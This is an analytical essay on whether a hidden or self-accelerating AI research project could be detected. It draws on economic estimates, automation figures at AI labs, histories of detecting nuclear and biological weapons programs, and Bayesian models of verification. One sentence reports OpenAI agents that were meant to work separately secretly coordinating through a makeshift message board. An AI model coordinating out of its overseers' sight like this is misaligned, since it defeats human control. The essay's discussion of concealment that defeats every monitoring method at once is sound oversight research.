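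Economists summarize this with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research accelerates. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Chan and colleagues derive the condition from a standard model of innovation, in which software quality *A* grows at the rate

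growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research labor helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *c* is a constant. The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

The best available estimates of *r* are slightly above 1 but very uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill that gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. The data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to better methods may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

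Software could still improve quickly if *r* were below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30 times in the first year. A rival would have reason to worry even though the pace was falling.

### Whether experiments would run short of compute

The main objection to software-only acceleration is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays fixed, millions of AI researchers could end up waiting to use them.

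*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far research labor can replace compute. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate is expressed as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

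The two models gave opposite answers. The first, which counted raw compute, gave an elasticity of 2.58, so acceleration would be possible. The second, which counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

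The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

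Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that this does not help if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, because better algorithms make those runs more powerful by the same proportion. The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations in two leading models suggests that small experiments often can. Gundlach and colleagues' work supports both sides, because the transformer's advantage looked modest in small models, but they could estimate its advantage in large ones by extending the trend.

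Even a partial compute limit would make acceleration much less likely. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case between Whitfill and Wu's two results, where compute contributes two-thirds of research output and labor one-third. With compute fixed, that cuts the effective returns to research by a factor of three, to below 1. Besides compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labor, data, and compute for training models and running AI researchers as possible limits.

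This dispute matters for monitoring because if a rival needs more chips to keep accelerating, analysts who count chips and new buildings have a chance of noticing. Otherwise, the acceleration can happen entirely inside data centers the analysts already know about.

### Familiar buildings, different work

A software-only acceleration would probably take place in some of the most closely watched buildings in the world. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that most of the construction would come before the acceleration began. Automated research can also pass for ordinary commercial work, so analysts could know the location and size of every large site and still miss the acceleration.

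Existing chips could run a very large number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

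OpenAI's work on a famous mathematics problem shows that a large automated project might use only a small share of a company's compute. On September 8, 2026, the company published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.) The agents worked a combined 880,000 hours, equal to about 440 years of full-time work by one person. If each agent had kept one H100-equivalent fully busy, the project would have used less than 0.6% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If each had used ten, the share would still have been under 6%.

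That project was in mathematics, but a laboratory could assign a similar number of agents to work on its own training methods. It would not have to publish the result, and it could return the chips to other work after four days.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example of chips being reassigned without outsiders seeing it. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total in use hardly changed. OpenAI was slowing its most advanced work, but a laboratory speeding up could just as easily move chips onto such work.

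### How much AI research is already automated

AI systems already do much of the work at the leading laboratories, though people still direct it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But agents did very little of the high-level planning, and they needed human help during more than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

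Neither figure measures how much faster AI itself is improving. An agent can work for hours on something of little value, and researchers may still have to wait for chips or a manager's decision. METR tried to measure the overall effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate applies to well-defined tasks, and that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

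The uncertainty is large even with that much access. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic did not give METR unrestricted access to its systems, and it removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too. Counting that compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. In one of Tadepalli's models, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times as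 much research labor with no extra compute would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

People who know Anthropic well disagree about whether it has crossed its own warning line. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that review, thinks the threshold has already been met (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). A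 rival that made such a threshold its red line would face the same disagreement with much less evidence.

### What might still leak

Faster improvement in released models is the easiest sign to observe. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many tests rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so a faster trend does not by itself indicate automated research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public tests, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

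Analysts could also look for compute beyond what a company's customers seem to need, but better software makes that need harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task, partly because of better chips. An analyst who used last year's costs could greatly overestimate customers' compute use and conclude that little was left for research.

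If Tadepalli is right that productive AI researchers need more compute for experiments, the laboratory would eventually have to buy more chips or divert some from serving customers. Outsiders might notice either change, but new construction takes much longer than reassigning existing chips.

Outsiders have so far learned more from public disclosure than from any of these signs. They know about the acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly because the companies published figures, gave evaluators access or had to inform investors. Chan and colleagues want governments to require regular reports on how much research AI systems do and how quickly algorithmic efficiency is rising. Such reports would help a government understand its own companies, but a foreign rival would benefit only if the government published or shared them, and a secret state project would not file one.

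Accidents are harder to keep inside a company. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. A laboratory that runs thousands of AI researchers risks revealing them through a similar accident. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring some automated research to take place on networks cut off from the internet, so that AI systems cannot escape. This would make the research safer but also make such accidental warnings less likely.

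## How detecting nuclear weapons programs compares

Intelligence services have searched for foreign nuclear weapons programs since the 1940s. Nuclear work leaves physical traces that few other activities produce, so it should be easier to detect than AI research. Even so, the services have often detected programs years late, and in 2002 they reported an Iraqi program that did not exist.

### What nuclear work gives off

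A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use, so a state has to enrich the uranium, usually to about 90%. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and the state then has to separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. This work can reveal itself in several ways:

- **Gases and particles.** Reprocessing releases radioactive gases, and a nuclear explosion produces isotopes that hardly exist in nature. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces in a building and find microscopic grains of uranium.
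- **Seismic waves.** An underground explosion shakes the ground differently from an earthquake. The organization that monitors nuclear tests combines seismic readings with sound waves in air and water and with radioactive samples.
- **Plants and materials.** A reactor needs a large cooling system, and centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, need special steel and motors.

The last stage, assembling a weapon, is much harder to see. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that it can take place in small laboratories. Monitors have therefore focused on uranium and plutonium production, much as AI analysts focus on chips.

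The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, has defined how much material matters and how soon inspectors need to notice its loss. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into a bomb's metal parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The IAEA uses these values:

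| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time. At each facility, inspectors try to establish that nobody has gradually removed a significant quantity over an accounting period. They also check often enough to notice if someone takes that much at once.

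Governments have not agreed on a significant quantity of compute. Any number they chose would soon be out of date, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb has stayed about the same for decades.

### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive particles on its filters. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the test, reports that this was the 112th alert from a new Air Force detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111.

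The Air Force sent up more planes, Britain made its own flights, and the US Navy analyzed rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. Scientists concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August, and President Truman announced it on September 23. The system had been running routinely only since that spring, so the United States might have missed a test held a year earlier.

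The system worked well, but it could only detect a bomb that already existed. The CIA was supposed to predict when the Soviet Union would have one. Its first estimate, in 1946, was 1950 to 1953, and five days before the test it was still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that further analysis made the estimates more precise but less accurate.

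The analysts' main mistake was about uranium ore. The United States and Britain had taken control of most high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. But an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for that much.

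The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. CIA analysts saw that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because it required more ore than they thought the Soviets had. In fact, the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals. Analysts could make a similar mistake about AI if they dismissed signs of a large Chinese project because export controls should have made it impossible.

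Moscow had much better sources on the American program. Fewer than 0.1% of the people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were Soviet spies, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Receiving the plutonium bomb's design from two of them reassured Soviet scientists that it was not American disinformation, and the scientists copied it for their first test. Spies also supplied methods of enriching uranium, plans for the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, a tiny sample of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's trigger.

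Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program. David Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved them any time, because they checked the stolen material so laboriously, but accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds Holloway's estimate plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. It argues that AI spies would matter most if progress depended on a few ideas that are easy to pass on, and less if it depended mainly on the amount of computing power.

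Most of the atomic spies acted out of conviction. Ted Hall, a physicist who volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union at 19, did not want the United States to be the only country with the bomb. Some AI researchers might feel the same way about superintelligence. American codebreakers later identified him, but the government never charged him because it was unwilling to reveal that it had read secret Soviet messages.

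### Two opposite mistakes about Iraq

In the 1980s, Iraq hid a large nuclear program even though it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. The IAEA checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared, so Iraq could develop enrichment equipment at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors were visiting. Davis and Kay, who served on inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and may have cost $5–10 billion.

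Analysts had been looking for the wrong technology. Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter ions curve more sharply. The United States had used this method in the 1940s, and American analysts thought it too slow and inefficient for anyone to choose again, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Export rules did not restrict the equipment. To avoid suspicion, Iraq ordered huge iron magnet cores from Europe in rough form and finished them at home.

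American analysts knew about Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, but thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. It had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to run a data center about the size of Huawei's Horinger campus. During the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building. Hundreds of Iraqis then rushed to remove equipment, which showed the site was important. The plant's purpose became clearer after an Iraqi engineer defected and described the project to inspectors.

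In November 1990, American intelligence judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Davis and Kay conclude that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one, although only 8 of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya were running and none had reached its intended performance.

Iraq's program also shows that a large project can stay secret much longer than you would expect from simple arithmetic. If each of 7,000 scientists had an independent 0.1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure within a year would be 99.9%. Yet Iraq began this enrichment work in 1982 and hid most of it for nine years. Many of those scientists probably joined later or knew only their own part, and all of them lived under a brutal dictatorship.

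American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and later overestimated it. In October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted the program and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the program since 1991. A presidential commission later examined the failure.

The agencies' main evidence of a nuclear weapons program was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which could be used in centrifuges. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, but analysts took this as a cover story. On biological weapons, the agencies relied almost entirely on a source code-named Curveball, who made up his account.

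The commission criticized analysts for demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons and for treating contrary evidence as further concealment, though it did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, given its history. Their approach left almost no evidence that could have changed their minds. Analysts tracking AI could make the same mistake by treating both a laboratory's published work and its silence as signs of a secret project.

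### Hidden plants in Iran, Syria and North Korea

An Iranian exile group publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, before the plant had enriched any uranium. American officials then expected Iran to build a second plant in secret, because inspectors at Natanz would notice any attempt to make weapons-grade uranium there. The Nation's *Iran Bombshell* quotes their reasoning from a 2009 briefing.

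Spy satellites detected digging in a mountain near Qom, Iran, according to Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*. Analysts wanted to know what the missiles nearby were protecting. But Qom was only one of several suspicious places, according to Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that American intelligence had known about the Qom site, now called Fordow, for several years before it gained high confidence in 2009 that the site was an enrichment plant.

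The United States, Britain and France announced the discovery that September. Construction had begun between 2002 and 2004, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), so they took five to seven years to identify the plant with confidence. The plant was still unfinished and did not start enriching uranium until the end of 2011.

The plant's size also gave a clue to its purpose. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to regularly fuel a civilian power plant, according to *Official Comments Qom Disclosure*. A data center's size reveals much less about its purpose, because companies run commercial AI at almost every scale.

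The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar is the best example of a secret project that another state found and destroyed in time. The dates below come from *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), Shoval and Limor's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018), and The Media Line.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Syria probably begins construction |
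| 2005–2006 | American analysts find the building in satellite images |
| March 2007 | Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, confirms that it is a reactor |
| April 2007 | Israel tells the United States |
| Late July 2007 | President Bush tells Israel that he prefers diplomacy |
| Early August 2007 | Syria finishes the last construction visible from outside |
| September 6, 2007 | Israel bombs the reactor |

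Israel struck about six months after it confirmed that the building was a reactor, and one or two years after American analysts first noticed it. Israeli leaders wanted to act before the reactor started, because bombing a running one could spread radioactive material. American officials thought it might have been only weeks from starting.

Satellite images had not been enough to identify the reactor. American intelligence had hints of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea from the late 1990s onward, and by 2005 it knew roughly where to look. But the images showed no obvious cooling system or heavy electrical supply, and Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to disguise the building's shape. In spring 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of handheld photographs, some taken inside the building. They matched the windows, doors and holes to the satellite images to confirm that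 both showed the same building.

CIA director Michael Hayden later said his analysts would soon have identified the reactor anyway, because Syria laid large cooling pipes to the Euphrates that spring. The nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, writing in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), was wary of an account in which the agency praised its own work. Israel's early searches had found nothing, and many of its intelligence officers thought looking for nuclear activity in Syria was a waste of time.

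American intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. Analysts believed it was part of one because they could see no other use for it, but they had not found a plant to separate the plutonium. Israel attacked despite this gap. A state that feared a rival's data center could face a similar decision with even weaker evidence of the center's purpose.

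In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American specialists a new enrichment hall at Yongbyon and said it contained 2,000 centrifuges. The United States had suspected North Korea of enriching uranium since at least 2002, and satellites had watched Yongbyon for decades. But North Korea had put the centrifuges inside an existing building after expelling inspectors in April 2009, and the public learned of the hall only because North Korea chose to show it. Davis and Kay had warned in 1992 that 1,000 or more centrifuges would be fairly easy to hide.

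### Biological weapons are a closer match

The Soviet biological weapons program resembles a covert AI project more closely than nuclear programs do in some ways. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of that work took place at Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to develop civilian drugs and vaccines.

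In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and told them much more.

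The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so the buildings and machines did not prove much. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts offered civilian explanations for what the visitors saw. A small sample of bacteria can also grow into a large supply, and model weights are even easier to copy.

| | Nuclear weapons | Soviet biological weapons | Frontier AI |
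|---|---|---|---|
| Unique emissions | Yes, though few from centrifuges | Only if something leaked | None; its heat looks like that of other industries |
| Dual use | Partial | Nearly complete | Nearly complete |
| Size of footprint | From one hall to a huge plant | Similar to drug factories | Huge for leading companies, smaller for older capabilities |
| Number of suppliers | Fairly few for specialized parts | Many | Very few for advanced chips |
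| Unmistakable test event | A nuclear explosion | None | None |
| Ease of copying the product | Hard; each bomb needs more material | Easy, from a small sample | Very easy; the weights are a file |
| Inspection rights | Treaty inspections in most states | None under the 1972 treaty | None between rival states |

AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one important way, because few companies make advanced chips. But the purpose of an AI project may be just as hard to establish.

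### Which lessons apply to AI

The nuclear and biological cases differ greatly in how long outsiders took to understand what was happening and in what finally convinced them.

| Program | Approximate delay | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | 4 years | Particles from the test |
| Iraqi enrichment, 1982–1991 | 9 years | A defector and inspections |
| Syrian reactor, 2001–2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside |
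| Fordow, 2002/04–2009 | 5–7 years | Several kinds of intelligence |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, 2009–2010 | 1.5 years | North Korea showed it to visitors |
| Soviet biological weapons, early 1970s–1989 | Over 15 years | A defector |

People with inside access provided crucial evidence in Iraq, Syria and the Soviet biological program. Satellites found important buildings but did not settle any of these cases alone. Records of purchases and shipments were also valuable. The calcium from Bitterfeld was the best early clue to the Soviet bomb, and Davis and Kay ask whether the sheer quantity of equipment Iraq bought should have raised suspicion. These programs all came to light, so the average delay for all secret programs could be longer.

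Purchases and human sources should also be valuable for monitoring AI. Chips are at least as good a clue as calcium was, provided that analysts don't dismiss the numbers when they conflict with what they already believe. Human sources may become scarcer, though, because an automated AI project would not need the thousands of scientists that Iraq's nuclear program did.

Other advantages of nuclear monitoring do not carry over to AI. An AI project has no equivalent of the 1949 Soviet test, which settled the argument over whether the Soviets had a bomb. An AI model is also harder to destroy. Israel could stop Syria's plutonium production by bombing one building, but an attack on a data center would not eliminate a model if its owner had already copied the weights elsewhere.

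Nuclear plants also take years to build, which gave intelligence services time to make up for slow detection. The United States and its allies took at least five years to identify Fordow, but still did so more than two years before it began enriching uranium. They would not have that much time to detect a dangerous AI project in an existing data center.

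## Combining the evidence on whether a hidden project would be found

Analysts looking for a hidden AI project would need to combine several sources, as American analysts did with Syria's reactor. Most of their searches would probably find nothing, but each failed search would still be some evidence that no project exists, because it might have found a real one.

### How much finding nothing is worth

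Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden project. If it exists, a satellite search would find it 60% of the time, chip accounting 50% and human sources 40%. All three find nothing. If the methods work independently, the chance that they would all miss a real project is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

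P(project, given that nothing was found) = (0.10 × 0.12) ÷ (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3%

To see why, imagine 1,000 rivals in this position. A hundred have a project, and the three methods miss 12 of them. The other 900 have no project. The analyst therefore finds nothing in 912 cases, and 12 of those rivals have a project.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. An official who began at 50% would still be at 11% after the same three searches, while one who began at 1% would be at about 0.1%. Nobody has a record of past hidden AI projects from which to calculate the right starting figure, so two officials can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about how likely a hidden project is.

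If a search finds something, the analyst also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose each method would raise an alarm 5% of the time when there was no project. A satellite alarm, taken alone, would raise the estimated chance that a project exists from 10% to 57%. If the other two methods then found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 31%.

### When one cause defeats every method

These calculations assume that the methods fail for unrelated reasons. If there is instead an even chance that the rival's concealment defeats all three at once, 50 of the 100 real projects are invisible to every method, and the analyst misses six of the others. Real projects then make up 56 of the 956 cases where nothing was found, or about 6%.

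| Searches that found nothing | Chance of a project if methods are independent | Chance if concealment may defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| Satellites | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| Satellites and chip accounts | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Satellites, chip accounts and human sources | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Adding more methods with the same weakness, even a hundred of them, could not bring the chance below 5.3%, because they would all miss the 50 invisible projects. A second year of finding nothing would lower that chance only from 5.9% to 5.3%, whereas it would lower it from 1.3% to about 0.2% if the methods failed independently.

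Most of the increase from 1.3% to 5.9% comes from concealment halving the methods' detection rates, to 30%, 25% and 20%. If the three methods were independent, those rates would leave a 4.5% chance that a hidden project exists. The rest of the increase comes from the methods failing together.

Methods for finding AI projects could fail together in several ways. If a government ran its project inside a known commercial data center, satellites would show a familiar building and a count of chips would show none missing. If AI systems did most of the research, there would be fewer people to recruit and fewer staff messages to intercept. Analysts can also weaken several methods at once by making a wrong assumption, as they did when they ruled out the enrichment method Iraq was using, because the assumption affects how they read every kind of evidence.

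Sources that look independent may also rely on the same leads. Satellite searches for data centers usually start from a public lead, so a site that nobody has mentioned may be missing from both the existing lists and the search. The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite images as independent information that can make those lists more credible, which is true when analysts use an image to check a site they already know about.

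Huawei's Horinger campus shows how much analysts can depend on a company's openness. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's documents to conclude that much of the campus is specialized for AI. The documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. A secret project would not publish such documents, and analysts would have more trouble interpreting the images without them.

Hiding a project from one detection method can also make it easier to find by another, as when a rival divides the project among many small sites. Suppose satellites would find a single large site 90% of the time and human sources would find it 30% of the time, but satellites would find a project spread across small sites only 10% of the time and human sources 80%. Together, the two methods would miss the large site 7% of the time and the small sites 18% of the time. A careful rival would choose the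 small sites, so analysts should base their estimate on the rival's best option rather than the average of the two.

### The AI 2040 model

The fullest public model of a covert AI project is in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario comes from researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, and it recommends the deal rather than predicting it. The main part of the deal, Plan A, would make all AI research public, place AI compute under verification and let many companies advance slowly together.

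A supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimates how much compute China could divert before such a deal began. It assumes that China starts a year in advance and runs the effort competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Under these assumptions, it estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

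These small percentages amount to a lot of compute because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median estimate of 1.5 million, about as much as Colossus 2 holds today. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000.

The interval measures how much China could divert, not the chance that a project would stay hidden. The AI Futures Project says the median of 1.5 million does not yet account for detection. After diverting the chips, China would have to house, power and staff them for years, and the United States might have strong suspicions well before it had unambiguous evidence. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but it is less sure of this than of its conclusion that better technology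 would rule out such a project by 2040.

The chance of detection also depends on how long the project needs. One reader calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, roughly 14 years after the pause begins. The reader asked why it would take so long when an open race would have needed only about one more year. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project would have very little. At the start of 2029, AI research elsewhere would be using about 100 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many as the covert project had.

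If the United States had an independent 10% chance of finding the project each year, it would have a 77% chance of finding it within 14 years, but only 27% within three. A large advance in algorithms would therefore make the project harder to catch, because there would be less time to find it, as well as more dangerous. The 77% figure is probably too high, because a project that has stayed hidden for five years is likely to be unusually well hidden.

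### Doubts about the model

In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. He thinks further work could considerably improve the analysis behind these results.

Several readers pointed out that if laboratories have to publish their methods, a covert project can use them too, which makes its small share of the world's compute more useful. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a problem, which is one reason it wants AI to advance through more chips rather than better algorithms. According to another reader, coauthor Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that regulation would have to be the main way to slow algorithmic progress, because publication alone could not be relied on to discourage research.

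A different critic expected secret cheating on too small a scale to provoke retaliation. The plan's target is 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute, but the critic found no comparable figure for research hidden inside the communications that inspectors monitor. Even meeting the compute target would leave room for a hidden project, because with 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, the unverified 0.1% would be 200,000, or about 20 sites of the size that satellites may start to miss.

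Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification could not work without trust. Each side would still have to rely on the other's initial declaration of its compute, and on the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the rules for judging evidence. An error in the initial declaration would be especially damaging, because later checks could confirm that every declared chip was in place while missing undeclared ones. Friedman also notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

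The authors' confidence about 2040 depends partly on reliable lie detectors and on ways to verify AI work without exposing private information. In the same discussion, one author put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world that had paused AI development at the level of top human experts, but added that they were not especially important to whether Plan A was a good idea. That may be right for the plan as a whole, but lie detectors matter more to the claim that nobody could still be hiding a project.

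Other readers thought the danger was overstated. One guessed that espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project if the great powers had already destroyed their chip factories to stop AI. That guess is about a world with far more political agreement than today's. The same reader expected the United States and China to fear AI too much to cheat, and suggested that most of a hidden project's chips would fail after about five years. Someone else replied that a government could fear AI and still want one slightly stronger than its rival's.

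### How independent six layers would be

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

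If each layer missed half of all violations, six independent layers would together miss only 1.6%. The layers would probably be fairly independent at declared data centers, because someone who broke a chip's built-in security would still have to deceive a separate device and keep the staff quiet. But a flaw in one widely used chip or device could affect thousands of sites at once.

The layers would overlap more in a search for a hidden site. Inspectors can't attach devices to chips they don't know about, and a chip's built-in security does little if the chip never reports to anyone, so the technical layers would help mainly by revealing that some chips were missing from the accounts. The three personnel layers would depend on many of the same people, all under the same government's surveillance. In the worst case, the six layers would work more like two, one based on missing chips and one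 on people. If each missed half of all projects, together they would miss a quarter.

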